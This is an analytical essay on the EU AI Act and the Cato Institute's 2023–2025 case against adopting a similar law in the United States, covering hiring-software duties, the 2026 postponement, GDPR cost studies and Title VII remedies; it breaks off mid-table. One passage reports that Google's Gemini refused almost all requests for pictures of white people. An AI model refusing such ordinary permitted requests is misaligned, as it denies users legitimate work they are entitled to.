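# The Cato Institute's case against the EU AI Act as a model for America

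## What the EU AI Act requires and why Americans argue about it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages, with the last large group following in August 2028. It also binds American companies that sell AI systems in Europe. Between 2023 and 2025, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that American lawmakers should not write a similar law.

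### How the Act sorts AI

The Act regulates AI systems mostly according to their purpose and much less according to the technology inside them. A company faces light rules if it uses a language model to answer questions about train times, but heavy rules if it uses the same model to rank job applicants.

The Act bans a short list of practices outright. The adopted text from the Council of the EU (2024) prohibits, among other things, AI that manipulates people into decisions likely to cause them significant harm, and "social scoring", or rating people by their behaviour and treating them badly in an unrelated setting as a result. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or, except for medical or safety reasons, use AI to read the emotions of workers and pupils. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few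 purposes, such as finding an abducted person, and normally only with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

High-risk systems are legal, but the provider (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) must meet set duties before sale. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices or lifts, that EU law already requires an outside body to check. Others are high-risk because of their use, and Annex III of the Act lists those uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. A system on that list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people, meaning they evaluate them automatically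 from their personal data, cannot be exempt. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

The Act requires disclosure for some systems, whether or not they are high-risk. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Providers of image, audio, video and text generators must mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial, and whoever publishes a deepfake must say it is one. For all other systems, such as spam filters, the Act requires little beyond some effort to teach staff about AI.

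Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

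### One example: software that screens job applicants

Some recruitment programs read CVs, score each applicant against a job description and give the recruiter a top five. Recruitment is on the Annex III list because such systems "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", according to *Employment*, a page of European Commission guidance for companies. A program that learns from a firm's past hiring can learn its past prejudices. On the Commission's reading, the tool is high-risk even if the recruiter can override it, because its ranking is a primary input to the decision.

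The Act's high-risk rules cover some hiring software but not all of it. A program that only schedules interviews, or checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register, is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that helps an applicant polish a CV is not covered at all, since the employer has no part in it. The applicant's location matters more than the employer's. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a law firm's briefing, an American company that uses a high-risk tool to assess candidates in the EU may come directly under the rules.

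Before selling the program, the vendor has to work through a long list.

- Risk management. The vendor identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduces them until it can judge what remains acceptable. It tests the program against measures and thresholds that it has fixed beforehand.
- Data quality. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The vendor has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and may exceptionally use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct them, if no other data will do.
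- Documentation. A technical file must show how the program meets the rules. The program must keep automatic logs, and the instructions to the employer must state its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.
- Human oversight. The design must let a competent person understand the program's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act specifically mentions automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too much.

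The vendor must then complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it has done all this. Vendors of hiring software carry out the check themselves, though some biometric systems need an outside body to do it. The vendor also signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark found on toys and kettles, registers the program in the EU database and keeps the paperwork for ten years. A vendor from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

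These duties include few numerical limits. The Act does not specify, for example, how large a gap in scores between men and women is too large, or what error rate is acceptable. Much of that detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A vendor who follows these standards is legally presumed to have complied.

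The employer, which the Act calls a "deployer," has fewer duties, listed in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to a trained person with real authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the program endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the program on them. An employer that substantially modifies the program or puts its own name on it also takes on the vendor's duties.

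Article 99 of the Act sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches by either party. A vendor with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure, so a start-up with a turnover of €5 million risks €150,000 at most. Banned practices carry the highest maximum fine, €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to the same 3% or €15 million.

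### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

None of the high-risk duties just described applies yet. Those for the uses in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them by sixteen months. The dates are now as follows.

| Date | Duties that start to apply |
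|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans; the duty to train staff in AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties for chatbots, deepfakes and newly launched generators; the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of output from generators already on the market before August 2026 |
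| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including job screening (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

According to the preamble of the Omnibus, the rules were delayed because the standards and the national supervisory authorities were behind schedule, and keeping the old date risked a significant increase in compliance costs.

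The amendment also loosened other rules. The 2024 text required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient knowledge of AI, while the amended text requires them to "take measures to support" that knowledge. Machinery containing AI is now largely covered by the separate EU law on machines. Some relief once limited to small firms now extends to somewhat larger ones. The law became stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce either and lack reasonable safeguards. To cut paperwork, the Commission wanted to drop registration for systems whose providers consider them exempt from the high-risk rules, but Parliament and Council kept it in a simpler form, according to another law firm's summary,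 Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

Even in December 2027, the duties will not apply to every screening program. A vendor that lawfully put a model of the software on the EU market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Cooley counts that date among the extensions, but it was already in the 2024 text.

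### Why the Act matters in American politics

The American argument reflects two opposed presumptions about new technology. A precautionary approach restricts a technology, or requires proof of its safety, before anyone has shown that it does harm. Permissionless innovation, a phrase the policy writer Adam Thierer popularised in a 2014 book of that title, lets people use a new technology freely unless a specific harm justifies a rule.

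Job screening shows the difference. The AI Act requires every vendor of a tool that ranks applicants to check for bias before the first sale, whether or not the tool has ever treated anyone unfairly. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already forbids employers to discriminate by race or sex, whether or not they use software, but applicants generally invoke it after the harm is done. Defenders of precaution can answer that a rejected applicant seldom learns how a program ranked her, so she may never know that she has a case. The AI Act as a whole mixes the two presumptions. Its rules for high-risk systems are precautionary, but it leaves spam filters about as free as American advocates of permissionless innovation would want.

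Americans have more reason to care about the AI Act because European law has effects outside Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. The effect is de facto when companies adopt the European rule everywhere because one policy is simpler than two. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights, such as seeing and deleting one's data, to its customers worldwide. A hiring software vendor would do the same under the AI Act if it sold its European version, bias checks included, to an employer in Ohio. Other governments can also copy the rule into their own law, which is the de jure effect. Brazil did so in 2018 with a privacy statute modelled closely on the GDPR, and Ohio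 would do so if it passed a law on hiring software similar to the AI Act. Apart from these effects, the Act applies directly, according to Cooley, to any company that places AI on the EU market or whose AI produces output for use there.

In 2023, when the Act was still a draft and ChatGPT was less than a year old, it seemed possible that the United States would copy the European law. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that the draft was already a blueprint for the whole world. Some American politicians also presented it as a model Congress could follow.

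The Cato Institute was among those who objected. Founded in the 1970s with money from the industrialist Charles Koch, it supports individual liberty, free markets and limited government, and it also opposes much regulation outside computing. It accepts no government funding and relies mainly on donations from individuals, with smaller sums from foundations and companies. Jennifer Huddleston, a lawyer and Cato's senior fellow in technology policy, wrote most of its work on the AI Act. She wanted the United States to keep the light-touch approach under which, in her view, its internet industry had grown.

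## What Cato's scholars argued, 2023 to 2025

Huddleston and her colleagues made their case in testimony, essays and policy papers, mostly in response to recent events in Washington. They usually criticized a style of regulation that they associated with Europe and saw spreading to Congress, the White House and the states, and they seldom wrote about the AI Act itself.

### Permission and labels

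In PYMNTS's *Cato Institute* (2023), a July interview on a business news site, Huddleston contrasted the EU tradition, in which innovators need a kind of permission from government before they start, with the American one, in which they release their products and the market determines which succeed. "Permission" describes the AI Act only loosely, since the vendor of a hiring program checks its own work and does not wait for an official to approve it.

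Huddleston's main objection was to regulating "AI writ large". People already encounter AI when they return a purchase through a shop's website, and she noted that harm from the use of data may look different in agriculture than in education. She wanted rules to address specific, clear-cut harms, many of which existing law might already cover. She also warned against basing rules on today's technology. AI might improve privacy, for instance by detecting log-in behaviour that is unusual for a particular user, and a privacy rule written without considering such uses could block them.

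In a 2023 statement to the Senate, Huddleston applied this reasoning to proposals that companies disclose when a product uses AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the whole economy, and she argued that the definitions in most bills would cover spellcheckers, search engines and voice assistants as well as ChatGPT. Nearly every product would then carry the label. Consumers would tire of it and stop reading it, but companies would still have to pay for it. Even consumers who read it would learn nothing useful, because a "contains AI" label doesn't explain what the software does or how well it works.

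This is a good argument against a universal label, but the AI Act does not require one, and it leaves the ordinary spellchecker alone.

In her Senate statement, Huddleston also called for soft law in place of statutes, which she said includes working groups where companies, officials and civil society agree on best practices. Such a group can set limits on a risky application and revise them as the technology changes. It may also conclude that an old rule should be removed or that a binding law is necessary. If companies need legal certainty, government can make the practices more formal. The AI Act's technical standards rest on binding duties, but a company can usually ignore a soft law practice it dislikes.

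### The four principles

In November 2023, shortly after President Biden signed a long executive order on AI, Huddleston published a Cato Institute essay that set out four principles for a light-touch policy.

1. Review existing law before adding to it. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and Huddleston thought it likely that the law already dealt with discrimination too. The review should also look for old rules that get in the way. In healthcare and finance, she suggested "sandboxes", in which regulators relax some rules so that companies can try out a product.
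2. Prevent a patchwork. At least 25 states had considered AI bills that year. Huddleston wanted federal law to displace state rules where necessary, while leaving states to decide such things as how their own agencies use AI.
3. Prefer education to regulation. People learned to question photographs and video, and she expected them to adapt to deepfakes as well. Florida had just required schools to teach social media literacy in grades six to twelve, and she proposed extending such lessons to AI.
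4. Watch the government's own conduct. Officials should speak well of the technology and use it where it improves public services, but under clear limits, especially in law enforcement.

She cited as precedent the American decision in the 1990s to leave the internet free unless regulation proved necessary. She credited that decision with much of the country's success in the industry and blamed red tape for Europe's weaker record.

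Under the first principle, a lawmaker worried about biased hiring software would start with Title VII and write a new rule only after finding a harm it does not cover. Huddleston wanted enforcement to focus on the malicious actor behind the tool. That approach suits fraud better than hiring, where a program can be biased without anyone intending it, though Title VII can cover unintentional discrimination too.

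The fourth principle is closer to the Act than the rest of the essay might suggest. Cato wants limits on how the police may use AI, and the Act sets some, such as its restrictions on live facial recognition.

### Biden's executive order

In March 2024, Huddleston told a House subcommittee that Biden's order moved the country towards a "precautionary and permissioned" approach. She cited the number of tasks it gave federal agencies, many of them groundwork for regulation. She also objected that the order nudged agencies to "do something" even where it left the decision to them, whereas a 2016 Obama administration report and the orders of Trump's first term had treated AI mainly as an opportunity. She worried that rules written with worst cases in mind would also block uses that nobody had thought of yet. AI was already helping to fight wildfires and enabling stroke victims to speak again.

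Her other complaint was constitutional. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law intended for national security crises. Huddleston said it forced developers of high-risk products to notify the government and submit to government-run "red teaming", or deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. This overstates the order, which required developers of the largest models to report the results of their own red-team tests. Her constitutional argument does not depend on that claim. Congress was still debating what to do about AI, and she argued that a president who regulates by order takes a power that Congress will find hard to recover. A later president with different views could also use that power.

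### AI as a tool for speech

David Inserra, Cato's fellow for free expression and technology, added an argument about speech. In *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression* (2024), he treated generative AI as a new means of expression that helps activists reach people in other languages or citizens look into controversial subjects. He compared the fear of AI-generated misinformation to earlier moral panics about new media. A World Economic Forum report, based on the views of 1,490 experts, had just ranked such misinformation as the most severe global threat over the next two years.

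Inserra thought regulation would narrow speech in two ways. Compliance costs would keep new companies out of the market, leaving users with a few large developers whose models refuse similar requests. Governments would also press developers to suppress "misinformation" and "hate speech", labels that can cover much speech that is lawful in the United States.

Inserra worried for new entrants because he relied on competition to correct the bias of private companies. Google's Gemini model, for example, had refused almost all requests for pictures of white people, including historical figures. He thought this a disastrous product but defended Google's right to sell it, and he expected dissatisfied users to switch to a competitor. Switching is easier with a chatbot than with a social network, because a chatbot is just as useful when the user's friends all use a different one.

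Inserra listed the AI Act among the EU laws he blamed for the weakness of European technology companies. Only 3 of the world's 50 largest technology companies were based in the EU. The AI Act cannot have caused that gap, since it entered into force about two weeks after his paper came out. He also thought the Brussels effect was probably reducing the variety of models available to Americans, but he gave no example of a model that a developer had changed for this reason.

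Inserra's alternative was a "risk-based" approach in which most uses of AI are innocent until proven guilty. The European Commission also calls the AI Act risk-based, but the two sides disagree about what should happen before anyone has shown harm. Inserra would generally let a vendor sell first and rely on existing law, competition, third-party certification and public education to deal with problems.

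Inserra was enthusiastic about soft law, but in the same paper he complained that the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement that governments signed at a British summit in 2023, was pushing developers towards restricting speech. These positions are in tension, because soft law produces voluntary norms of this kind. He accepted that some of these norms would be bad and argued that a competitor can challenge a bad norm more easily than a bad law.

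### The same argument against the Trump administration

Huddleston's warning about a later president soon became relevant. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. At a Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that overregulation could prevent a new industrial revolution, but also promised to keep American AI systems "free from ideological bias", as Fortune (2025) reported.

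A Cato Institute blog post welcomed Vance's attack on European rules but objected to his promise to make sure that AI models are unbiased. The post argued that a government could do this only by regulating the models' content or pressuring the companies. The government would also have to decide what counts as neutral, even though every model reflects somebody's choices. The post counted ChatGPT's avoidance of racial stereotypes as an ideological choice, though a widely accepted one. It favored a market in which people can talk to an AI Jesus in Lucerne or a Karl Marx chatbot and compare the answers.

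The post also argued that companies would release models more slowly, and learn less from their mistakes, if every offensive answer carried a political risk. Its example was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016 that learned from Twitter users and was soon producing offensive messages. Microsoft withdrew it within 48 hours, and engineers learned not to let strangers on the internet train a chatbot.

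Matthew Mittelsteadt, a Cato research fellow, made the same argument in comments to the White House science office that Cato published in March 2025. He asked the administration to oppose bias that governments impose and leave other bias alone. The administration did not take this advice. In July, Trump signed an order to make AI systems ineligible for federal contracts if officials deem them "woke", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

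In a statement from the Cato Institute, Mittelsteadt praised parts of the administration's AI plan, including its review of burdensome federal rules and its support for open-source developers, but called the use of purchasing power to shape models the plan's "biggest error". He said that attempts to remove perceived bias had not worked technically and that foreign customers would not want models that followed an American government's whims.

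A purchasing rule leaves a company free to sell a different model to everyone else. If the company builds only one model, the rule could still affect other customers, much as the de facto Brussels effect does. Huddleston made a similar case in 2026 in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, opposing the use of export controls and informal pressure, as well as procurement, to pick winners among AI companies.

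### A warning against importing the European model

Cato's most explicit text on the AI Act came from an outside author, Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. In *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, which Cato published in June, Levine (2025) warned against "importing a European-styled AI regulatory regime". He described the Act as a product of the precautionary principle and said it was already discouraging developers from launching models in Europe.

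Levine's central idea was opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by making a choice. A regulation's opportunity cost includes the staff time spent on paperwork and the products that nobody builds because of the regulation. Voters can see the harm a product causes but not the products that were never built, so Levine asked lawmakers to be as sceptical about rules as about new technology. He supported this by comparing the American and EU economies. In 2023, for example, venture capital investment in start-ups was 165% greater in America than in the EU. Such a gap has many possible causes, and the comparison alone cannot show how much of it is due to regulation.

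Mittelsteadt told legislators in Massachusetts that a rule delaying driverless cars leads to more deaths, even if its purpose is safety. He pointed out that nearly 45,000 people died on American roads in 2023, and that the driverless car company Waymo had reported 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have.

Levine's main domestic target was Colorado's 2024 AI law. In the paper, he says it prohibits innovations "whose safety has not been demonstrated beforehand", but that overstates it. By his own fuller description, such a law requires developers and users to identify and reduce possible harms, which is a lighter burden than proving a product safe. He preferred Utah's approach, which clarifies how existing law applies to AI and lets companies seek relief from particular rules.

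These texts differ in how directly they address Europe.

| Text | Discusses European regulation | Names the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS interview with Huddleston, July 2023 | Yes | Only in the reporter's words |
| Huddleston, Senate statement, 2023 | No | No |
| Cato Institute, four principles, November 2023 | Yes | No |
| Huddleston, House testimony, March 2024 | No | No |
| Inserra, July 2024 | Yes | Yes, in a list of EU laws |
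| Cato Institute, post on Vance's speech, 2025 | Yes | No |
| Levine, June 2025 | Yes | Yes, as a model to avoid |
| Cato Institute, Mittelsteadt's statement, July 2025 | No | No |
| Mittelsteadt, Massachusetts statement | No | No |

None of them criticises a particular provision of the Act or the way it sorts systems by risk.

### The shared argument

None of the authors set out the whole case as a formal argument, but their reasoning fits together roughly like this:

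1. AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its uses are harmless or beneficial.
2. Nobody, including regulators, can predict all of those uses.
3. Rules imposed before harm will therefore block some good uses, including products that would have made people safer. They will also favour large companies that can afford to comply.
4. Existing law already covers many of the harms that people fear, such as fraud and discrimination.
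5. Soft law, education and competition can deal with much of what remains, and lawmakers can write a narrow rule for a serious harm that is still uncovered.
6. The United States treated the internet this way and prospered, while Europe regulated early and fell behind.
7. So the United States should keep its light-touch approach to AI and reject a precautionary one, except perhaps where the harm would be catastrophic or irreversible.

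The first premise is a weaker objection to the AI Act than to a law that treats all AI alike. Huddleston's remark that harm looks different in agriculture and education could almost be used to defend Annex III, which lists education but not agriculture. Cato's case against the Act's rules on hiring software depends on the third, fourth and fifth premises being true of hiring software in particular.

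The second premise can also support the other side. If nobody can predict how people will use AI, then nobody can be confident that the harms will be small or that a law from 1964 will cover them. Cato might reply, as the Tay case suggests, that companies can correct a bad product in days, while legislatures may take years to correct a bad law. That reply is convincing when the failure is public and easy to undo. It is weaker when a screening program ranks women too low for several years without anyone noticing, and it fails when the harm is permanent.

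### The exception for catastrophe

In a Senate statement, Huddleston allows for that last kind of harm, saying that regulation should target harms or applications "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible". The statement ends with a looser standard, under which lawmakers may write narrow rules for harms that existing law does not address. The two standards are compatible if the looser one applies to harms that have already appeared and the stricter one to harms that have not, though Huddleston does not say this.

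The stricter test, on its most natural reading, requires a high probability as well as a terrible outcome. Suppose a use of AI has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $20 billion, so a rule that removed the risk for $1 billion would be well worth it. The rule would still fail Huddleston's test, because a 2% chance is not "highly likely". Many people who worry about advanced AI have unlikely but disastrous risks like this in mind.

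Inserra, by contrast, accepted "extreme caution" for some applications, such as autonomous weapons able to wage war, without first asking how likely a disaster was. He also thought AI companies should stop their models from giving instructions for biological weapons, but he did not propose a law requiring it.

Hiring software would not qualify for either exception. The Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk are a closer case, since they apply to few developers and concern large-scale harm. Whether Huddleston's exception covers them depends on how likely one thinks such harm is. In 2026, Juan Londono, a technology analyst at Cato, accepted that more powerful models would bring additional risks, but still advised the Trump administration to avoid rigid rules until people better understood the benefits.

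## Do rules imposed before harm cost more than they prevent?

Cato's case compares the cost of advance rules with the harm they prevent, but it is mostly about the cost. The evidence on cost is better than the evidence on harm prevented, though most of it concerns the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

### Three products that ran into the GDPR

In a June statement to the House of Representatives' AI task force, Huddleston (2024) gave Cato's most concrete evidence, that Meta, Google and ChatGPT had "all faced a delay" in launching in Europe. She attributed the delays to requirements that fit AI badly, such as those on obtaining consent and on deleting data after training, rather than to poor privacy practices. Deletion is hard because a trained model does not store each person's posts separately. Everyone's posts have slightly changed the same billions of numbers, so removing one person's influence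 may mean training the model again.

Google's delay in launching its chatbot Bard in the EU was short and mostly about paperwork. In June 2023 the company told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it would launch Bard that week. The DPC had received no detailed briefing and no data protection impact assessment, Silicon Republic reported. The GDPR requires this written analysis of privacy risks before a company uses personal data in a risky way. Google launched on 13 July, about a month late. It had given users more information and more control over their data, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). It still faced a three-month review, according to The Irish Times' *Google launches Bard chatbot in Europe* (2023).

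Meta waited much longer. In March 2024 it told the DPC that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the training in June. It also held back its assistant, Meta AI, because without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience" (Baker, 2024, *Meta Delays Launching AI Models in Europe Amid Regulator Concern*). Britain, which kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, also asked Meta to pause (ICO, 2024, *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI*). Part of the wait came from the regulators' uncertainty. In September the DPC asked its European counterparts how the GDPR applied to AI models, and they answered in December with general criteria. Meta then revised its plans and set 27 May 2025 as the date to begin training, more than eleven months after the pause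 (DPC, 2025).

OpenAI released ChatGPT in Europe and America at the same time, in November 2022, so its European launch was not late. DW's *Google's AI model faces probe over data use in EU* reports that Italy's regulator suspended it the following March over breaches of privacy law. It returned about a month later. Huddleston said that the delays did not stem from "inherent violations of privacy", but her source for the ChatGPT case is a Reuters report headlined "OpenAI's ChatGPT breaches privacy rules, says Italian watchdog".

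All three disputes concerned the GDPR and began before the AI Act entered into force, so they are only indirect evidence about the Act. They do support the narrower claim that a duty to analyse risks in advance can delay an AI product, especially when regulators have not decided what the duty requires. Europeans also benefited from the delay, because Meta gave them a simpler form for refusing to have their posts used, a longer notice period and filters on the training data. In the statement, Huddleston does not weigh these benefits against the delay.

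Her stronger point is about data minimisation, the GDPR principle that a company should collect no more personal data than it needs. Larger and more diverse data sets can make a medical model more accurate and a hiring model less biased, so a privacy rule can work against safety or equality. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting vendors use sensitive data to correct bias when nothing else will work.

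### What economists found after 2018

In a 2018 working paper, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. They estimated that, relative to the United States, weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6%. They had only a few months of data from after the change, and some investors may simply have waited to see how regulators would behave.

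In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR, and the arrival of new ones fell by half. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users. The drop in new apps mattered more, because nobody can predict which apps will become popular, and halving the number of attempts also removes some future successes. The economists estimated that the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run. This is the best quantitative support for Levine's argument about products that never get built.

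In a third study, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, on more than 27,000 websites. Its use fell by 15% just after the GDPR took effect, and the market became 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both changes had largely disappeared by the end of 2018, though the effect on advertising tools persisted.

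None of these studies puts a value on the privacy people gained, so none can show that the GDPR's costs exceeded the harm it prevented. Their findings also apply only partly to the AI Act. The GDPR applies to almost any business with customer records, while the Act's heavy duties apply to listed uses. I expect a smaller effect on software in general, and possibly a larger one on the makers of hiring tools, who have to do much more than update a privacy notice.

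Cato is particularly worried about small firms. Its paper *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World's Next Tech Revolution* argues that start-ups are least able to bear compliance costs, and that rules based on model size or computing power favour large companies. The app and website studies support the first claim. The second is doubtful for the AI Act. Its computing threshold adds duties only for developers of the largest models, so a newcomer with a more efficient model avoids them.

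Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect", disputes the broader claim that regulation made Europe fall behind. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she instead blames a market still divided by language and national law, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules that discourage risk, and a failure to attract enough foreign talent. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the GDPR took effect, so the law cannot explain why they developed in America. Her argument is weaker against the studies above, which compare Europe before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, because capital markets and bankruptcy rules did not suddenly get worse that month. Regulation can be a minor cause of the historical gap and still reduce investment today.

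### Estimates of the AI Act's own costs

The best-known estimates date from 2021 and concern the first draft of the Act. The European Commission, which wanted the law to pass, estimated that a typical high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop would need another €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 to check compliance. Together that is 5% to 9% of the development cost. Employers and other users would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

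These figures exclude the largest cost for some vendors, the quality management system that the Act requires. This is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank that worked on the estimates for the Commission, estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. Companies that make medical devices already have such a system, but a start-up with one hiring program probably does not, and could spend more on the system than on the program itself.

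The cost per applicant depends heavily on the number of applicants. A vendor at the top of both ranges would spend about €344,500 in the first year. That is roughly €3.45 per applicant with 100,000 applicants and €172 with 2,000.

In 2021, the Center for Data Innovation estimated a much higher total cost of €31 billion over five years, and almost 20% less investment in AI. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help to fund. CEPS replied that the center had misread its work. The highest overhead, about 17%, applied only to high-risk systems at companies that were not already doing any of the required work. CEPS is more convincing on this point because most AI systems are not high-risk.

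After the postponement, ITIF returned to the subject with *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, in which Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies will bear most of the cost because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. Of the 12 developers likely to have passed the computing threshold, 7 are American and 1 is European. She also objects that the maximum fines depend on worldwide turnover. Microsoft's turnover was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, compared with about $13 billion a year from AI.

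The 7% fine she emphasises would be about $19.7 billion for Microsoft, which is more than its AI revenue. But that fine applies only to banned practices. The limit for breaching the rules on general-purpose models is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, which is still a large risk where the law is vague. However, a possible fine is not a compliance cost, and a company that follows the rules should not be fined.

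### Complaints from people who want regulation

Some legal scholars support risk-based regulation but criticise the Act for departing from it. They say a risk-based law should weigh benefits against dangers, and that the Act mostly considers dangers. For example, an opaque diagnostic model might detect more tumours than one that doctors can interpret. EU medical device law allows a manufacturer to argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does. These scholars also want evidence for the list of high-risk uses. When the Commission proposed the law, it conceded that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it never explained how it had chosen the areas in Annex III.

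This criticism is more damaging than Cato's general objection because it concerns the Act's contents. It also leads to a different remedy. The Commission could correct some of these faults and keep the rest of the Act, because it can add or remove high-risk uses and issue guidelines without a new law.

Leufer, of the digital rights group Access Now, and Hidvegi, formerly of the same group, object from the opposite side in *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*. They argue that the EU weakened human rights protections when it moved from the GDPR's rights-based approach to risk tiers. Under the GDPR, a person can ask to see her data whether or not the company's use of it is risky. Under the AI Act, most protections depend on which category lawmakers have put the system in. If lawmakers leave a harmful use off the list, the Act gives little protection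 to the people affected.

Both complaints can be right. A list drawn up without much evidence may burden harmless software and miss harmful software, which would raise the law's cost and reduce the harm it prevents.

### What the postponement shows

The sixteen-month delay to the high-risk duties partly supports Cato's case. The EU had set a deadline before the technical standards existed, so vendors could not know exactly what they had to do. The delay took effect only six days before the old deadline, so a careful company had probably already spent money preparing.

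The duties have never applied, so nobody has yet observed what a vendor spends on full compliance or how many biased programs the checks catch. The delay therefore doesn't show whether the duties cost more than the harm they prevent. It does weaken Huddleston's claim that cumbersome regulations cannot adapt, since the EU changed this one less than two years after it entered into force. However, the change also makes applicants wait longer for protection.

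### A rejected applicant in America

Cato's alternative depends on existing law. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes the same position. Its paper *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that the law should hold organisations accountable for discrimination, fraud or negligence whether a person or a machine caused it.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at an American company, and its screening program passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women. The women's pass rate is 60% of the men's. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 80% as a rough sign of discrimination. A rejected woman can bring a claim under Title VII without showing that anyone meant to discriminate. The usual steps are these:

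1. She files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), normally within 180 days, or 300 in states with their own agency.
2. If the EEOC does not resolve the matter, she can sue, and must show that the program disadvantages women.
3. The employer can answer that the program measures something the job really requires.
4. She can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally good method with less effect on women.

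A rejected applicant faces a difficulty before the first step, because the pass rates are in the company's files and she can usually demand them only after a court has found her complaint plausible.

As Cato expects, applicants can sometimes use existing law to challenge hiring software, but it can take years. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle an EEOC case over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had discovered this by applying twice with different birth dates. Derek Mobley, who had been applying for jobs since 2017, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its platform. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

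Enforcement also depends on who governs. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of unintentional discrimination, and the EEOC later moved to close its pending ones. Applicants can still sue, but they have to do more of the work themselves.

| | AI Act, from December 2027 | American discrimination law |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The vendor, before sale | Usually the applicant, after rejection |
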